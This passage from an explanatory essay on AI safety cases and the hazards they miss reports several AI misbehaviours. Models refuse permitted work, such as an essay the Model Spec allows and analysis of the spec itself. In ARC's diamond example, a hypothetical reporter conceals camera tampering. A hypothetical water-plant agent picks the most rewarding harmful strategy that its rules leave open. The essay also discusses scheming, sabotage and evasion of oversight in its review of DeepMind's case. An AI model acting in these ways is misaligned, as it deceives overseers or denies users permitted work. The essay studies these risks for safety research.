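W is false because the agent can also reach the fluoride pump. Coverage depends on W, and support for W has to come from the work that went into the list of hazards, not from proofs about chlorine.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a statement like W a side-claim. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases, most steps of the argument should have one. Writing W down lets reviewers challenge it, though it does not make W true.

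Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all accidents of modern aircraft to failures at the stage where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and none to faulty verification. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find only three of them in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for AI with mathematical guarantees. Hazard analysis is not among the three, though Bloomfield and Rushby say it may be implicit.

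### Reasons to doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. In 2015 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, set out a method called eliminative argumentation. Engineers who use it list the reasons a claim might fail and try to eliminate them one by one. Defeaters come in three kinds:

- **Rebutting:** the claim is false. "The agent overdosed the water last March."
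- **Undermining:** the evidence is unreliable. "The engineers tested the sensor only in cold water."
- **Undercutting:** the evidence is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. "The proof covers chlorine, and the agent can also reach the fluoride pump."

Gaps in coverage are usually undercutting defeaters, so a reviewer who only checks whether each claim is true will miss them.

Goodenough and co-authors express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. This measure has the same weakness as a percentage score for a catalogue. Engineers who never think of fluoride might eliminate eight defeaters out of eight, and a reviewer who did think of it would lower their score to eight out of nine, though the plant would be no less safe.

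In Assurance 2.0, engineers have to refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. Working through the known defeaters isn't enough to reach that goal, because the new information might be a hazard that nobody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also recommend counter-cases, in which reviewers build an argument against the safety case.

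### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, and found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal risk was among the "Open" hazards, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

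The analysts had therefore listed the danger without dealing with it. A reader could have noticed this without hindsight, because the list of hazards contradicted the claim that everything was under control.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Nobody at the aircraft's home base helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

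Auditors of military safety cases also tended to check the process and not the substance. A witness at an earlier inquiry, into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had made the same complaint, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave also passes on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, against claiming in a safety case that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and then referring the reader to a hazard log whose entries are less clear-cut. The list of identified hazards can also be much shorter than the list of all hazards.

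Haddon-Cave wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to have a major role in writing its safety case. He also proposed the name "risk case", so that authors would not start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The safety case's top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it had such goals.

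Let D mean that the model could cause severe harm, T that it can act covertly as well as the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, such as knowing facts about its own deployment. The argument is

D ⇒ (T ∧ A)

¬(T ∧ A)

therefore ¬D.

DeepMind based the second line on tests of the model. The logic is valid, so a critic has to question a premise or ask what the words mean.

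*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid settling on the same doubts, and then divided up the detailed work. They credit the Assurance 2.0 method with helping them find problems, although one of them, Bloomfield, co-developed it.

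The reviewers began by checking the scope of the safety case. DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm", and another DeepMind paper leaves the threshold for society to decide. An auditor can't sort histories into harmful and harmless without a definition, so the reviewers defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" was also unclear, because it could mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

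DeepMind's wider safety framework evaluates misuse, misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research separately. The reviewers point out that this leaves out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. They couldn't tell whether the safety case was meant to cover that situation.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was only research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and considered most of its gaps typical of the field.

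### Does severe harm require stealth?

DeepMind supported the stealth premise by comparing AI with human staff. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The case cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

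The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed and nobody was hiding anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

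Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the only counterexample to the claim as they define it, but one is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

Both incidents are relevant even though they were accidents and the paper is about scheming, because the top claim isn't limited to scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike incident is direct evidence against that assumption. It would be a weaker example if DeepMind narrowed the claim to scheming, because it shows that controls sometimes miss a dangerous change but doesn't show that anyone could count on them to miss it.

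Severe harm without stealth would count as "assumed away" in a coverage audit. DeepMind's tests provide no evidence about it because the first premise already rules it out.

### Who found which defeaters?

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark the 10 that DeepMind had already named. The grouping below is ours.

| Part of the argument | Named by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
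| Scope of the top claim | None | The claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming |
| Abilities needed for severe harm | None | Stealth might be enough without awareness; awareness might be enough without stealth; the deployment might supply part of both; it might supply information or access that the case expects a model to need awareness to get; the evidence does not show that experts agree on how much awareness is needed |
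| Comparison with human staff | AI might have superhuman skill in one area; it might act faster; it might have more opportunities to cause harm; its oversight might be weaker; economic pressure might discourage strong oversight | The case gives no evidence of how well oversight works in practice |
| Stealth tests | They might be too hard or too specific; low scores might not show inability; the human results used for comparison are few and noisy | They mostly examine the model without the tools and software around it |
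| Situational awareness tests | They might be too hard or too specific; low scores might not show inability | The pass mark is arbitrary; the tasks are too narrow |

DeepMind had named 10 of the 14 defeaters about oversight and testing, but none of the 6 about scope and the abilities that severe harm requires. The numbers are small, and the doubt about low scores appears twice. Still, the pattern is plausible, because people who have built an argument know where its parts are weak but may find it harder to notice what it leaves out.

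DeepMind expected its case to hold in the near future despite the defeaters it had named. The reviewers object that DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. They suggest that DeepMind narrow the top claim, provide evidence about oversight and test the whole deployed system. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply.

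The reviewers also assessed how strongly the tests support the case. One measure comes from I. J. Good, whose work also gave us the estimate of unseen incident types. It compares how likely the evidence E is if a claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false:

P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C).

Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail a task 90% of the time, and a model with it 60% of the time. One failure then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which is weak evidence that the model lacks awareness. Eleven independent failures would give 1.5¹¹, or about 86. DeepMind used 11 awareness tasks, but the reviewers found that nine of them tested essentially the same ability. That leaves about three distinct tests, and failing all three gives a ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

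These figures are only an illustration. The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective. The two who did this part found the exercise useful but not its outputs. They concluded that the tests moderately support the claim that the model lacks the specific behaviours tested, and weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

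### A risk handed to another document

A safety case can also look complete because its writers have passed part of the problem to somebody else. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The case's top claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

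The authors divide this risk budget among three branches.

| Type of harm | Maximum chance | Where is the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm involving human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate case on misuse |
| Mistakes without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Another separate case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This case |

The three limits add up to 1 in 10,000. But three quarters of that budget is for cases the project excluded, so even a flawless argument about scheming would support only the remaining quarter.

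The addition also needs every harm to belong to some branch. If H is the set of all unacceptable harms, and H₁, H₂ and H₃ are those in the three branches, then

P(H) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + P(H₃) whenever H ⊆ H₁∪H₂∪H₃.

The argument fails if a harm appears in no branch. Branches can overlap, because counting a harm twice only makes the total more conservative.

RobotCorp puts each mixed scenario in the branch of its dominant cause, and the authors record as a defeater that nobody has tested this rule. Suppose a dishonest employee misuses an agent that also has aims of its own. The team writing about scheming could classify this as misuse. The team writing about misuse might assume that the agent does only what its user asks, since another team is dealing with scheming. Both documents could be sound, but neither would cover the scenario. The DeepMind reviewers couldn't place this combination.

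Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their draft with British guidance on malicious insiders. The draft did not cover an AI that helps a malicious person gain access to the company's systems, because they had left misuse to another safety case. They accept that in a real project such a gap might mean the team had chosen the wrong risks to focus on.

The scheming branch also has an arithmetic problem. It splits again into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's own systems. The draft allows the first up to 1 in 40,000, which is the whole budget for scheming, and sets no limit for the second. According to the draft, the allocations are not settled. As they stand, if the other branches used up their limits, any risk from the company's own systems would push the total above 1 in 10,000.

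A reviewer should read every document that a safety case relies on to establish a claim, checking that it exists, covers the same version of the system and defines harm in the same way. RobotCorp's team considered reusing DeepMind's case but found that it didn't fit, because its claim relied on Google's internal oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. The $1 billion threshold supplied by the reviewers was also 100 times RobotCorp's limit.

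### What do reviewers get to see?

DeepMind's reviewers worked mainly from published documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen much more material in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are similar to safety cases.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places.

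METR was more critical of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. This objection is an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one, because the risk may well be very low even if the report does not show it.

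METR saw an unredacted version of the sabotage report, so it could judge whether the redactions removed anything important, which readers of the public version can't do. It reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the second. The DeepMind reviewers, who had no such exchange, write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

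In February and March 2026, METR also assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

Companies also let outsiders test their models without having them review a whole safety argument. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of abilities such as scheming and offensive cybersecurity. Such tests can show that a claim about a model is wrong, but to show that a safety case omits a hazard, somebody has to compare the test results with the safety case.

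When reviewers look for gaps, the scope of their agreement may matter as much as the depth of their access. If an assessor's agreement covers scheming and the company deals with misuse elsewhere, the assessor may have no right to examine cases that involve both. Outside review is also still partly optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

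### Should the hazards come first?

Feakins and colleagues think many safety cases for frontier AI start from the wrong point. In established practice, engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and build the safety case from that work throughout the system's life. Developers of frontier AI tend to begin once a model exists, and use test results to argue that it lacks some dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, whose safety comes from decisions made throughout their design rather than from test aircraft not crashing. They also criticise a published AI safety case that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim.

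The DeepMind review supports much of this criticism. The reviewers found three informally described threat models in DeepMind's paper, but no hazard log and no argument that the list was complete. DeepMind had started from the abilities a scheming model would need. If it had started from the ways severe harm could happen, it might have noticed that some of them don't require those abilities.

But the traditional approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour it, concede that the developer typically doesn't know where customers will use the model or what safeguards they will add. Much of the hazard analysis then falls to the customers, as it did at RobotCorp.

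The traditional approach also produced the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems had the fatal hazard on its list, and the aircraft still flew. Feakins and colleagues call this danger "paper safety". Their survey of published work and their own case study can show that AI safety cases depart from established practice, but not how many more hazards that practice would find. Their recommendation seems sensible for the coverage step, because nobody can check that all hazards are addressed without a list of them.

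### Can language models find defeaters?

Four person-months is a long time to spend on one safety case when companies release models every few months, so researchers have tried using language models as critics. In early results on two systems, *CoDefeater* (2024) reported that language models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones.

Viger and colleagues tried the idea on two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control (317 nodes) and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage (506 nodes). Each node is a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The AI produced 171 defeaters, and people assessed each one by hand. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a way to automate that assessment. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to characterise and manage defeaters once someone has raised them.

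These studies are encouraging, but a well-written defeater is not necessarily important. A better test would be to give a language model a safety case with a serious omission and see whether it finds the omission. The Nimrod case would be a poor choice because the model's training data probably includes accounts of the accident. Researchers could instead use a new case and keep the human reviewers' findings secret until the model has finished.

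How people prompt the model could also matter. If it examines a case one node at a time, it will tend to find doubts about what is there, as DeepMind did with its own case, because a missing hazard has no node to examine. It may work better to show the model a description of the system without the safety case, ask how the system could cause harm, and compare the answers with the hazards in the case.

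A further problem arises if the critic is the model whose safety is in question. Barrett and colleagues treat interference with the safety case as a risk in its own right. In their draft for RobotCorp, the coding agent takes no part in the review, and nothing it writes carries weight unless somebody has checked it independently. Reviewers could still read such a model's list of defeaters for ideas, but they shouldn't treat a defeater's absence from the list as evidence that the case has no gap there.

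## How do people search for catastrophic cases nobody listed?

Reviewers of a safety case start from a document, but researchers have also developed ways to look for catastrophes that no document mentions. They search for scenarios where the system satisfies its safety property and every assumption holds, yet the result is still a disaster.

Let L be the set of histories that end in a catastrophic loss, such as a hundred residents in hospital. The target is any history in

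M∩A∩P∩L.

The searchers don't need to know in advance how a disaster happens, because L describes only the outcome, whereas H in an ordinary audit describes a particular course of events. They still have to define L. If they count only illness among residents, the search will never report a worker who breathes in chlorine gas.

### Working backwards from a broken goal

In obstacle analysis, engineers take a goal and ask what could defeat it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed the method in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) because first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. For example, a journal might want every referee to return a review within four weeks. This goal fails if the request gets lost or the referee has the wrong deadline in mind.

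If G is the goal and Dom is what the engineers know about the domain, a condition O is an obstacle when

O, Dom ⊢ ¬G

and O is consistent with Dom. The consistency requirement removes obstacles that could never happen.

At the water plant, suppose the goal is "no live pathogens leave the plant" and the river water always contains some. The engineers would work like this:

1. Negate the goal: at some point, live pathogens leave the plant.
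2. List what must be true for the goal to hold. The water needs enough chlorine, and the chlorine needs enough time to work.
3. Negate each condition. This gives two obstacles, "there is too little chlorine" and "the chlorine has too little time".
4. Repeat until each obstacle is specific enough to picture. The chlorine might have too little time because firefighters are drawing so much water that it rushes through the plant.

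The fire is a new scenario that both chlorine limits permit. The water could leave the plant with 1 mg/L of chlorine, well within the limits, and still carry live pathogens.

The method also tells the engineers when they can stop. A set of obstacles is complete when

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊢ G,

which means that if none of the obstacles occurs, the domain knowledge guarantees the goal. No catalogue of past incidents offers a test like this, but the guarantee is only as good as the domain knowledge.

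Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an aircraft whose software enables reverse thrust when the wheels turn. The design assumes that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. Three obstacles to this assumption are that the wheels are not out, are blocked, or are aquaplaning. The list is complete if the engineers accept that the wheels always turn when none of these obstacles is present.

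That rule can be false, although it sounds safe. When an aircraft lands on one side first, as the A320 did at Warsaw, the wheels on the other side can be extended, unblocked and not aquaplaning, but not turning because they are still in the air. Engineers who accepted the rule would have a formal proof that their list was complete, even though it lacked this obstacle.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system, which had two major failures in October and November 1992. One of its goals was for an ambulance sent to a nearby incident to arrive within 11 minutes. One obstacle they derived was a crew getting lost in an unfamiliar area. An older system had reduced this risk by sending ambulances only to incidents in their own part of the city. The system that failed dropped this policy, and its replacement restored it.

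The obstacles covered the problems that occurred during the two failures and many others that could have occurred. This is encouraging, but van Lamsweerde and Letier had the published accounts of the failures, so hindsight may have helped them, as it may have in some evaluations of STPA.

*Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, 2012) automated most of the manual work of deriving obstacles, which are conditions that lead a system to violate a goal. It combines a model checker with a program that learns rules from examples. The model checker finds one history that violates the goal and one that satisfies it, and the learning program generates conditions that are present in the first and absent from the second. An engineer selects the likely and severe ones, and the software adds the assumption that they never happen. The process repeats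 until the model checker finds no more violations.

In the simplest example, the goal is for a train to stop at a stop signal. The first violation the software finds leads to the obstacle "the driver does not respond", and the next leads to "the signal is not visible", perhaps because of fog. The software then finds no more violations and reports that the set of obstacles is complete. Brake failure is missing because the model has variables for the train, the signal, its visibility and the driver, but none for the brakes.

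For the ambulance service, the software found every obstacle that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand. It also found new ones, some of which matched real cases, described in the official inquiry, in which dispatchers had allocated ambulances incorrectly. Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues later proposed a way to revise the goals automatically as well, in *Risk-driven revision of requirements models*.

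### A proposer against a critic

A critic who argues in ordinary language can bring up the brakes even if nobody has added a variable for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep powerful AI under control, uses such a critic in its research. A "builder" proposes a method, and the critic, called the "breaker", describes a possible world in which the method goes badly wrong.

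*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. The property "the camera shows the diamond" permits a theft, because a plan could remove the diamond and make the camera show a false picture.

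To predict the false picture correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the trick. The aim is therefore to train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions about what it knows. One exchange goes as follows:

- **Builder:** train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.
- **Breaker:** the reporter might learn to say whatever a person watching the footage would believe. In simple cases this matches the truth, so training can't distinguish it from honesty. When somebody tampers with the camera, the reporter says that the diamond is safe.
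- **Builder:** have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the correct answers. If the operator exploits one of 100 software flaws, a viewer might check three others and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the viewer would then give wrong answers during training.
- **Breaker:** the reporter might imitate a far more careful viewer, who checks all 100 flaws. It would pass the new training too. But it would still reason only with ideas that people have, so it could miss tampering that no person would understand.

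Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals that others later sent in. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a reporter that imitates a viewer gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the explanations that fit the footage, which makes its answers vary without making them more honest.

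The breaker's world must be consistent but doesn't have to be likely. It must also show a clear failure, in which the AI understands the question, knows the right answer and gives a wrong one. The builder can ask for more detail and win the round by finding a contradiction. Christiano and colleagues set this strict test because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

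This strictness is a drawback for engineers who need to build a system, because a breaker who is allowed to use unlikely worlds can reject a property that would have worked well in practice. The method also has no equivalent of the completeness condition, so if the breaker gives up, the property might be sound or the breaker might just have run out of ideas.

The breaker has the advantage of not being confined to the model M. At the water plant, a breaker could object that the chlorine limits don't prevent harm if the fluoride pump sticks open. A model checker couldn't find this case unless M had a variable for fluoride. Researchers have tested proposed definitions of low-impact AI in much the same way.

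Defining the problem more precisely makes it easier to decide who has won a round. Friedl et al. (2026) use causal influence diagrams to define the problem of getting an AI to report its beliefs honestly. These diagrams map how an agent's decisions depend on what it observes and how they affect how well it achieves its goals.

### Rewarding a simulator for crashes

A computer can also search for failures if engineers have a simulator. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the conditions that a simulated system faces and earns a higher score for causing failures in likely ways. Researchers used this method on aircraft collision avoidance. Later, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

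The program controlled how the pedestrians moved and how much noise there was in the car's sensors. At each step it lost points according to how unusual its choice was. If the run ended in a collision, it lost nothing more. If there was no collision, it lost another

10,000 + 1,000d,

where d was the remaining distance between the car and the pedestrian. The best strategy was therefore to cause a collision through the most ordinary events possible.

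With this scoring, the program tends to find crashes that the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Corso and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each problem and left combining the remedies to future work.

To make the crashes more relevant, researchers used RSS, the driving rules that Mobileye audited. They counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the ordinary scoring, but it broke the rules in all of those found with the new scoring, usually for over a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

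To make the failures more varied, researchers gave the program extra points for failures unlike those it had already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, counting a failure if any of them came too close. With the ordinary scoring, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had stopped. With the extra points, 15 were caused by a pedestrian, 4 by the front car braking too little, and 6 by the second car following too closely.

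Corso and colleagues wanted to find faults in the car, and their RSS filter suits that purpose. A coverage audit needs the opposite filter. If f is the share of the run in which the car breaks the rules, their search keeps collisions where f is above a threshold, but the permitted collisions are those where

f = 0.

In one such case, from their own examples, a car brakes hard and a pedestrian still collides with its front corner, although RSS classifies the car's behaviour as proper at every step.

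Many permitted collisions would happen under any reasonable rule. To find the rest, an auditor could replay each collision with a more cautious car. If the cautious car avoids the collision, as a slower car might have avoided the child behind the parked car, the property may be too weak.

The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, and this simulator had no floods, police officers or people trapped under a car. The search also treated all collisions alike and favored likely ones, so an unusual crash that killed ten people would score lower than an ordinary one that bruised somebody. Finding no failures does not prove that none exist, whereas the backward search that Bak and Tran used on ACAS Xu can prove that the rounded version of that system has no near collisions.

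### Scenarios written by language models

AI companies describe how their chatbots should behave in documents written in ordinary English, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents can omit harms just as a formal safety property can, although they are not formal properties themselves and model checkers cannot take them as input. Researchers have begun to use language models to find the omissions.

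Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and asked language models to write requests in which the two conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. They also wrote versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. After removing failed attempts, they had over 410,000 scenarios.

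Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. If half the models' answers score 1 and the other half score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

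Models from different companies might disagree because their specifications differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models, which should all follow the Model Spec, and had three AI judges check their answers against it. All five models failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification. If a user asks for risky information that might be for legitimate research, refusing goes against the principle "assume best intentions", but answering goes against the safety rules. In other scenarios, very different answers all passed because the specification did not distinguish between them. For example, every model refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defence, but only some suggested safer ways for users to protect themselves.

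The percentages depend heavily on how the judges' opinions are combined. The failure rate is 9.7% if at least two of the three judges must object to an answer, and 49.4% if one objection is enough. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the specification's wording differently.

A more serious limitation is that a search for disagreement alone misses cases where all the models make the same mistake. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues judged to violate the Model Spec's instruction to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The search would also miss a dangerous request that every model was willing to help with, which matters more for catastrophes.

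The search also underrepresented some of the most dangerous subjects. Zhang and colleagues note that safety measures prevented the models from writing many scenarios about genuine biological and chemical risks.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (October 2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, avoided the problem of shared behaviour by checking the text of the Model Spec. They divided it into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and asked a language model to find pairs that no single answer could satisfy and to describe a concrete situation for each. Commercial models often refused to analyse the document in depth until the researchers replaced the names of OpenAI and its models.

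The method reported 13 contradictions, of which people confirmed five, at a cost of about $11 each. One arises when a user asks for comments on a piece of code that contains an error, and wants only code in reply. One rule forbids the model from changing anything the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. But the method finds only conflicts between existing rules, so it has nothing to compare if the specification has no rule about some harm.

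*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes using disagreement between models to repair definitions of harmful content at the technology company Cisco. When models from different companies classified a conversation differently, software traced the disagreement to an ambiguous passage and drafted a correction for a person to approve. The definition of harassment grew to over 300 lines. The detailed definitions produced up to 57 times less disagreement than one-paragraph definitions.

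That is a large improvement in consistency, but models can also agree on a bad definition. Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from different companies because related models share biases, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Other researchers search for cases in which a model breaks its specification. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) reports that violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6, and violations of OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2. These figures measure compliance, so they don't reveal what the documents leave out. Anthropic also warns that searches for failures often produce scenarios tailored to the models under test. Another model may have a lower failure rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

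### The nearest unblocked strategy

Even a search that finds many gaps can falsely reassure people if the system is also good at finding gaps. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If engineers forbid a harmful strategy, a strong optimizer moves to the best one still allowed, which may be very similar to the first and just as harmful.

Suppose the water company rewards its agent for saving chlorine, and the plant has a second dosing point just before the outlet. The engineers have catalogued the first two strategies in this table and written a property to exclude each. The savings figures are invented.

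| Strategy | Chlorine saved | Is the water safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never dose | 100% | No | Excluded by the lower chlorine limit |
| Dose only just before the outlet | 50% | No, the chlorine has too little time | Excluded by a minimum treatment time |
| Stay at the minimum dose even when the water is alkaline | 30% | No, the chlorine is too weak | Permitted |
| Adjust the dose to the water | 0% | Yes | Not a harm |

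Harm coverage is 100%, because the properties exclude everything in the catalogue. The agent then chooses the third strategy, since it saves the most chlorine of the remaining strategies. A controller that ignored cost might seldom have chosen it. In general, the agent looks for the history in M∩A∩P with the highest reward, so the engineers gain little by removing other harmful histories if the one with the highest reward remains.

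The argument applies only if a harmful strategy yields more reward than the safe ones and the agent is capable of finding it. The first condition is often met because precautions usually reduce reward. A simple controller that follows a fixed rule does not search for strategies, so a high score on a good catalogue is stronger evidence for that kind of system.

Engineers can also guard against unlisted cases by leaving a margin. If they raise the minimum chlorine level from 0.2 to 0.5 mg/L, it may be high enough for alkaline water too, even if nobody considered that case. Margins work when the danger grows gradually with the quantity that the property limits, but they don't help with a different kind of harm, such as too much fluoride. They can also make a system less useful. For example, RSS requires longer gaps between cars when engineers assume the worst about every car's brakes.

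The engineers could also use broader constraints rather than forbid bad strategies one at a time. For example, they could let the agent choose only from dosing schedules they have already tested, and disconnect it from the fluoride pump. This would block many strategies that nobody has listed. It would also block some useful ones, such as an unusual dose after a flood muddies the river, so the engineers would need to check again that the plant can still treat the water properly.

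The engineers can also repeat the search whenever they add a rule, because each new rule changes which strategy is best. Adaptive stress testing suits this because it is a form of optimization. The engineers could give the search program the agent's own reward and have it look for the harmful history that earns the most reward without breaking a rule. If longer searches keep finding new histories like this, the properties still have gaps. Companies already revise their specifications in response to what people find. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's Model Spec a "living document" that changes as new cases come to light.

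Repeated search works only while the searchers are at least as good as the agent at finding loopholes. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about adding cameras to protect a diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. They think having many independent sensors is sensible, but doubt that these would hold up against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they call continually adding more "unnecessarily dangerous and unstable". They would prefer a reporter that reveals any tampering, so that the AI would gain nothing by fooling the cameras.

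## Can catastrophic harm from advanced AI be stated formally?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause disasters such as human extinction. A formal rule against these disasters is harder to write than one against a water plant making people ill. Several groups have proposed ways to write one, and an auditor can test their proposals in the same way as the chlorine limits.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

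Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees, because testers can always miss a serious failure. Guaranteed Safe AI, their name for a family of approaches, has three components:

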